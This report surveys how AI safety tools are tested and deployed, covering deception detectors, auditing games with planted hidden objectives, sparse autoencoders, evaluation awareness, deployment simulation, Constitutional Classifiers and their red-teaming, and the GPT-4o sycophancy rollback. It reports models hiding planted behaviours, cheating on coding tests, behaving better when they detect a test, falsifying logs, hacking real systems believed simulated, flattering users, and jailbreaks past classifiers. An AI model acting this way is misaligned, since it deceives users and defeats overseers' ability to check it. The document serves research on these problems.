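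Bad labels can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a test set has 100 answers labelled deceptive, but 60 of them are only role-play. A perfect detector of real deception would flag the other 40 and get a true positive rate of 40%. A detector that flags only role-play would get 60%.

Researchers can sometimes label a model's answer as deceptive because the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this a sound source of labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without written reasoning. But if researchers label all other answers honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model doesn't write about. They then can't tell whether a detector picks up deception itself or only text about deception.

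These arguments don't prove that existing detectors fail. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also catch strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it does. A company would want that evidence before it paused a release because of a detector's alarm. Their experiments are small and mostly involve Google's models, so they don't show what share of the labels in existing data sets is wrong.

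### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers can test a tool on a model that they have deliberately trained to have a particular flaw, so they already know what the tool should find. Such a model is called a model organism. In an auditing game, one group trains the flaw into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, even where those systems reward bad answers. Of four teams, the three that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered this objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but one exercise with four teams can't show which tool made the difference.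 The exercise is also hard to repeat, because the teams now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others by training on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the team also trained them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

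The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, and could submit ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. In a real audit nobody would know which guess was right, so the success rates overstate how well every tool would work, but they can still be used to compare the tools.

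| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
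| Altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal workings. They put the model in situations that its training against confessing did not prepare it for. For example, when the model has to write the user's messages, it may produce the kind of user that appeared in its training. The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

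### Whether a good tool helps its user

Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The agent sometimes failed to use a useful tool. When it had to write its own prompts for raw text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of the runs. With the helper model, a single request gave the agent a large and varied set of prompts and answers. Without the helper model, success rates for the three best tools fell to between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly below the rate for chat alone.

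Other tools distracted the agents. The Petri transcripts mostly covered dramatic situations with an opportunity for sabotage, and agents that read summaries of them questioned the model about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Altering the model's activations to encourage honesty was even worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

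The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. A tool that examines the model's activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a close clue to what the model was doing. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but not the question that would have exposed the cheating.

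A developer who tests an auditing tool on its own therefore has little idea whether it will improve an audit. She has to test it with the investigator who will use it, and repeat the test if the investigator changes. The figures show how these tools performed when Claude Haiku 4.5 used them. A stronger agent or a person might have used them better.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

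How the researchers planted a flaw strongly affected how easy it was to find. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% on models that had learned the flaw from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Researchers who tested only the easier group would have recommended tools that are nearly useless on the harder one.

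Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose flaw arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all of their models may be too easy a test. Earlier research found that this sort of narrow training changes a small part of a model's activations in a way researchers can readily interpret, but a natural flaw might have more diffuse effects. Their models also kept whatever quirks Llama already had, and an agent that discovered a real problem among them would have got no credit for it.

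Smith and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that a model trained to behave badly may have learned a reflex with no aim behind it. Researchers can instead try to plant a belief in the model and let the behaviour follow, but they then have only the usual methods for checking that the model really holds the belief. Training the model to conceal the belief makes the test more realistic but less certain, because researchers can no longer find out whether the planting worked by asking the model.

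Planted flaws are therefore more useful for rejecting tools than for approving them. If a tool can't find a flaw that its developers planted, an auditor has good reason not to trust it when it finds no other flaws. If it does find the planted flaw, she has learned only that it works on flaws made in that way.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Researchers can instead give a tool a task whose answer people can check, and compare its results with those of the simplest method that does the same task. They have done this with sparse autoencoders, for several years among the most popular tools for interpreting language models.

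A model's activations are hard to interpret because each number in the list plays a part in representing many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given piece of text. The hope is that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one concept that a person can name. In a simple version, the autoencoder turns activations x into features f, and then turns the features back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

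f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't require a feature to match a human concept. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They can't check whether the names are correct, because they have no list of the concepts the model uses.

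Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder's features are useful. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Smith and Nanda tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Detectors built on the features did worse than a simple probe on the original activations. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and made further research on them a lower priority, though it had found them fairly helpful for spotting faults in data sets.

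In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification data sets. They chose conditions in which a list of meaningful features ought to help most: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder features won on some individual data sets. However, results did not consistently improve when the researchers added these features to a collection of standard methods and used validation data to choose among them. The features also seemed good at revealing misleading patterns in the data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods.

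Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results come from using autoencoders on concepts that are already known. Someone who doesn't yet know what to look for has no labelled examples to train a probe on, but an autoencoder might suggest where to start.

AuditBench comes close to testing this idea, because the agent has to discover a behaviour that nobody has described to it. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any of the four groups of models, though they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. Two of the methods with a helper model did better still, succeeding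 in 15. The team had also used the regulation-sceptical model while developing its tools, so this case is weak evidence about new models.

The reply by Peng and colleagues remains plausible, because presenting the features differently might help an investigator more. But the evidence so far gives developers no reason to prefer an autoencoder when a probe or a well-chosen prompt will do. These comparisons also have a limit that is hard to avoid, because tasks with checkable answers also give simple methods labels to learn from. A tool could do worse than simple methods on all of these tasks and still be the best one available for finding a hidden aim, where no labels exist.

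### Measuring behaviour instead of intentions

A developer can measure what a model does without determining what it intends. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on such tests.

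A safety score may not measure harm at all. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal separately, and having specialists such as psychologists decide what a good response would be.

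Many tests also stop after one message. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation shows what the user is doing. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and reply to the tested model. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

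Companies often use language models to grade these conversations, but the graders make mistakes. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that they can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own company. An answer that opens with a warning may pass even if dangerous instructions follow. To address this, Anthropic compares the graders with human experts. This works where experts can recognise a bad answer by reading it, as they usually can with instructions for a scam, but it works much less well for deception.

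### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised the underlying worry about the system card for Claude 4 Opus, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model. If a company had unknowingly released a deceptive model, nostalgebraist asked, wouldn't its system card look much the same?

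Anthropic found evidence of the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The news site Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, and that it tended to behave unusually well in those cases. When researchers suppressed activation patterns linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more prominent.

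Testers have begun to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, as well as how they behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research, and studied how well the models could tell such scenarios from real deployment. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its safety argument is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

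OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is given. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is in a test. During one stretch of training OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities rather than safety, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

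Later training can remove this reasoning from what a model writes. In a scenario where an agent has a reason to falsify its logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of that stretch of training and o3's release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to reason about the scoring without writing it down.

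Awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI reports an example of the second effect. Models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is for. The metagaming study offers a possible example, in which a model correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the scorer rewards obedience to every instruction. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help it compare models even when they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The post gives no figures for either finding, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap was or how reliable the ranking is.

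A model that believes it is in a simulation can do real harm if it is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic later recreated one incident in a real simulation with two newer models. It found that both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. The models might refuse if they thought the target was real, but the original incidents show that a model can mistake a real target for a simulated one.

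### Forecasting behaviour from recorded conversations

Testers can make a test realistic by building it from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes a random sample of recorded ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next answer, and automated graders check it for known kinds of misbehaviour. If 20 answers in 100,000 show a certain fault, the team forecasts the same rate after release. Once the model is in use, the team runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the rates.

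Unlike the other methods, this one gives OpenAI a prediction that can turn out wrong. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The team also measured whether GPT-5.2 treated the simulated conversations as tests.

| Measure of awareness | Real use | Simulated use | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate call to the model, when asked, classes the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
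| The model's reasoning shows awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

Simulated use closely matches real use partly because everything before the final answer comes from a real conversation. The result for the traditional tests is still remarkable, because the model, when asked, recognized nearly all of them as tests, often from obvious cues such as an exam-style question.

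When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the results, although it had improved the method after the model's release.

For that model, a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well as the simulation. It had a smaller error in 9 of 20 categories, and the simulation was no better on average. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8.

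The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from the period when it was in use. The model and the kind of conversation were now the same, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the artificial environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

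The environment matters even more for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so a second model has to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a language model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the team gave the simulator the original run, a matching copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to some network services. A more capable model may still detect a simulation from small inconsistencies, and OpenAI expects to have to keep improving the simulator.

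Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private records, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time. An independent auditor could learn something from such forecasts, but would need better data to challenge a company's own figures.

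Rare failures are a harder problem. Suppose that a catastrophic failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

and it would take about 30 million to raise that to 95%. Old conversations may also contain nothing that triggers a failure made possible by a new ability. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents that deliberately search for situations in which a model misbehaves.

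The comparison with real use can also miss problems, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. If they can't detect some form of deception, they will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may do less.

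## How does a research prototype become part of a live system?

A tool that does well in laboratory tests still has to run on real traffic, at a cost the company will accept, without blocking many ordinary customers. Anthropic has published figures for most stages of this process for its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its models from helping with weapons. An early version refused nearly half of all traffic, while the January 2026 version flags about one query in 2,000.

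### The usual steps

Engineers usually introduce new software gradually, so that its faults affect few people at first. They can introduce a safety tool the same way.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on labelled data | Misses and false alarms on known kinds of case | Performance on traffic unlike the test data |
| Test on logged traffic | Roughly how often the tool would flag ordinary users | Rare problems, unless the sample is very large |
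| Shadow running | Flag rate, load and cost on current traffic | Misses, and how people react when the tool blocks them |
| Public or limited trial | Weaknesses that motivated attackers find | The false alarm rate among ordinary users |
| Staged release | Complaints, delays and faults, while few people suffer them | Rare harm, and attackers outside the early group |
| Monitoring after release | New attacks and changes in traffic | Harm that the monitor also misses |

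Most of these steps appear in Anthropic's accounts of its classifiers, and OpenAI uses recorded conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour. In a staged release, which is general engineering practice, a company switches a component on for perhaps 1% of users, compares them with everyone else, and widens the share if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic describes a different kind of staging, in which its classifiers first covered one subject and one new model.

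A shadow run tests the tool under the current load, which a sample of logged traffic from the past can't do. A logged sample can also be too small to show how often the tool flags queries. A detector that flags 0.05% of queries would flag 2.5 on average in a sample of 5,000, and in about 8% of such samples it would flag none. A month of live traffic gives a much better estimate of the flag rate.

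A shadow run can't show what happens once the tool starts to block. Blocked customers may rephrase or leave, and attackers learn from each refusal. It also doesn't test the blocking mechanism. In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, one participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely. The January 2025 paper traces this to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more fragments of text after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow run would have recorded a success, because the classifier itself had worked.

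### From a prototype to a usable classifier

| Version | Refusals on real traffic | Added compute | Robustness result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | High, no figure given | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only (January 2025) | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% | Over 95% of automated attacks blocked |
| Public challenge (February 2025) | Not used on customer traffic | No figure given | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
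| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | No figure given | "Moderate" | 98.3% of a set of older attacks blocked |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) | 0.05% flagged in a shadow run | About 1% | No universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours |

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject. Anthropic concentrated on these because a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

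The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic had a language model generate training examples for each item on the list, so it can cover a new danger by adding rules and generating more examples. For the prototype, Anthropic trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers, both built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded.

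Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. About 183 actively took part and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

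The team had set the prototype's thresholds for robustness, so it refused about 44% of traffic. The red-teaming showed that the approach could withstand attack, but it is much weaker evidence about any version that customers would tolerate, because a classifier that blocks nearly half of ordinary conversations will stop many attacks just by blocking so much.

To make the system usable, the team switched to smaller classifiers, wrote a much longer list of harmless content and reset the thresholds. With rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. The better-known figure of 0.38% comes from a version with rules for chemical weapons only, so part of the apparent improvement comes from blocking fewer subjects. The 0.38% figure is also imprecise, since it represents 19 extra refusals in a sample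 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

The robustness figure for this version comes from automated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time when the model's own training was the only defense and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The set of attacks was fixed, but it included kinds that were not in the classifiers' training data.

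### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, almost 14,000 people tried to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, in a challenge open to anyone. The 339 who got Claude to answer at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another's jailbreak was a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

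The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. But a real attacker may have far longer than a week.

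The grader also needed checking. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and regraded the two participants who had stopped one question short.

A successful jailbreak doesn't always restore the model's full abilities. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on seven of the eight questions, the passing answers contained less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's answers. On the other question, they contained slightly more. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so these scores may understate what they could have obtained.

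### Use with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on in May 2025. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out, and its policy required stronger protection in such cases. Anthropic said that acting early allowed it to refine the protections before it needed them, though the policy meant it was also relying on the classifiers to some extent.

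The classifiers that went live were smaller than the ones the public had attacked, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false alarms, so it warned that they might be less robust. It therefore tested the intended release version separately. On a set of attacks that outsiders had devised against an early system, the new version blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This is encouraging, but those attacks weren't designed for the new version. Before the launch, a new bounty programme let people adapt their attacks to the classifiers, which were guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. That programme and other red-teaming revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had remedies.

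Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. It also describes an exemption for vetted customers with a legitimate need, such as some scientific organisations. A narrow scope means false alarms affect fewer people, but it also limits the protection the tool can offer.

After the release, Anthropic ran more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks that the live ones had missed. It also offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hired companies to watch public forums and black markets. These efforts help only if the company can act on what it learns. Anthropic reported that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but that deploying it could take days.

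Anthropic tested this kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. A language model generated variations on attacks from the first half of the red-teaming period, and Anthropic trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A company that repairs a classifier after every successful attack therefore has to keep testing it on harmless questions, or the classifier may block more and more legitimate science.

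### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further red-teaming showed that checking prompts and answers separately left gaps, because some answers look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used one classifier to check both together. This took more compute, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it to form a cascade, and then replaced that first classifier with a probe. The successive systems compare as follows.

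| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe (final) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

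The reduction in added compute is large and plausible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the classifiers add about 1% to compute for traffic like that of Claude Opus 4.

In the paper, the final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about 32% lower than the previous generation's 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% in its summary because it compares the final system with the 0.38% rate from January 2025. It also calls the month of testing a deployment there, although it was a shadow run.

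The gain in robustness is plausible but uncertain because it is estimated from so few discoveries. If the final system had been as weak as the previous generation, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. Assuming discoveries are independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of their finding one or none. The comparison is also imperfect because the team changed the questions and rewards during the work, and the systems guarded different models. According to the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

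A new attack method can quickly overturn a good red-teaming result. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, although the announcement does not make clear which version the attack defeated.

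### An auditing tool released openly

Petri, the automated auditing program in the AuditBench comparison, came into wide use by a different route. It uses one language model to simulate users and software tools in long conversations with the model being audited, and another to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on work.

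Anthropic first used its automated auditing agents internally, for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a joint project with OpenAI. The UK institute tried a version before its release. Anthropic published the code in October 2025, and the initial tests covered 14 models, according to The Decoder. With the code public, outside researchers could run the tool, change it and dispute its results.

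Petri needed no shadow run because it doesn't handle live customer requests. If it wrongly flags a model as deceptive, a researcher wastes some time reading a transcript. The more serious danger is that it misses a problem and people are falsely reassured, and its poor performance in AuditBench is a reason for caution.

Most of the maintenance work on Petri has gone into making its tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made changes for this purpose and added 70 scenarios. The third version introduced an optional add-on that runs tests with the same instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Anthropic has since handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company. The UK institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research.

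### Interpretability in system cards

Interpretability methods are now used in the release process to gather evidence about the model, and they do not directly affect users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internal workings before release.

The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on an intermediate version of the model and looked for features that had become more active by the end of training. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the features whose activity increased most were related to fake or fictional content. This suggested that the model was increasingly treating the scenarios as artificial, and that its good behaviour might partly depend on this.

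This finding led to the suppression experiments described earlier, one of which used 100 scenarios. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of them and mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80%. Misconduct rose to 8–9% when the team suppressed the most effective patterns, but stayed at zero when it suppressed some others. It also stayed at zero when the team suppressed ten random features, which makes it less likely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

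Sparse autoencoders had done poorly as detectors of known problems, but here they were needed only to find something worth testing. The experiment is weaker because the team chose how strongly to suppress the patterns by trial and error, and because the patterns could reflect something else that affects behavior as well as awareness of tests. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but described this search as far from conclusive.

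The company has continued to use the method. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such features can help an auditor decide where to look, but before using one to block users' requests, a company would need to test it for false alarms and misses, as it would any other detector.

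### What stops prototypes

Published accounts mostly describe tools that reached live use, so the evidence about what stops the others is indirect. Most of it comes from the changes developers had to make before they could use a tool.

The compute a tool needs is the easiest obstacle to measure. Reading questions and answers together made the classifiers more robust, but it took 150% of the previous compute, which made it unattractive as a product until the cascade reduced that amount. Probes saved even more compute. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs roughly 21,000 times as much arithmetic per fragment of text as a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model.

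The need to avoid delay also limits the design. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a classifier that waited for the whole answer would hold up every customer. It must instead score the unfinished answer repeatedly, and one mistaken score can cut off a harmless reply. Anthropic's probe therefore smooths its scores over neighbouring fragments, much as the Gemini probe does. Monitors that run after the conversation can be larger and more accurate, but they can't stop the answer from reaching the user.

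An overall refusal rate can hide over-blocking, because the false alarms fall mostly on people who work near the forbidden subject. In the January 2025 paper, false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In the later work, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A rate of 0.05% would be trivial if the errors were spread evenly across users, but a biologist might run into them every week.

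Upkeep depends on what the tool takes as input. A separate classifier takes text, so it can in principle guard a new model without retraining. A probe takes the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4 did not by itself produce a probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shire and Kim showed that keeping the old probe is risky. Even with text classifiers, Anthropic's policy is to review its safeguards again before it releases a significantly different model or offers an existing one in a new product.

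A research team may lack the time or the access to production systems that this work requires. The 2026 classifier paper has 29 authors, 15 of whom worked on infrastructure or on monitoring live traffic. At Google, Kramár and colleagues thank a separate group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, for adding probes to the live versions of Gemini. With so many people involved, a prototype with good results could plausibly go no further than a paper, though neither paper describes a tool that failed because nobody was responsible for it.

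## What goes wrong when an untested method is used at scale?

A prototype that is only described in a paper doesn't protect or mislead anyone. But other methods have reached large numbers of people before anyone had tested them properly, or after tests had shown that they were weak. Some of these tools were inaccurate, and others accurately measured the wrong thing.

### Weak accuracy at release

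In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released a free classifier that judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Schools were worried about cheating and wanted such a tool. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

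Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, of which AI wrote 20. At those rates the classifier flags about 5 of the 20 and about 7 of the other 80, so most of the students under suspicion are innocent. A clean result means little either, since AI wrote about 15 of the 88 unflagged essays, or 17%, compared with 20% before the check. If π is the share of essays that AI wrote, a flagged essay is more likely to be AI-written than not only when

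0.26π > 0.09(1 − π), so π > 0.09 / 0.35 ≈ 26%

The rates on real essays may have differed. OpenAI set the public tool's threshold to keep false alarms low, but warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and that students could edit a text to evade it.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that the classifier would sometimes be wrong and that people shouldn't rely on it alone. OpenAI said it was releasing the classifier to find out whether imperfect tools like it were useful. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

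So the ordinary accuracy test had revealed the weakness before release, but nobody had published a test of how the tool would affect teachers' decisions to accuse students. Researchers could have given teachers essays of known authorship, shown the classifier's verdicts to half the teachers, and counted the wrongful accusations in each group. This would also have tested OpenAI's warning to combine the classifier with other evidence. A teacher who suspects an essay often has no other evidence, so the verdict decides the matter despite the warning.

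Universities kept using other companies' detectors. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, Times Higher Education reported that Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. If people wrote nearly all of those essays, even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 650,000 were wrongly flagged.

### Measures that miss the harm

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

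OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose and why the review before launch missed it.

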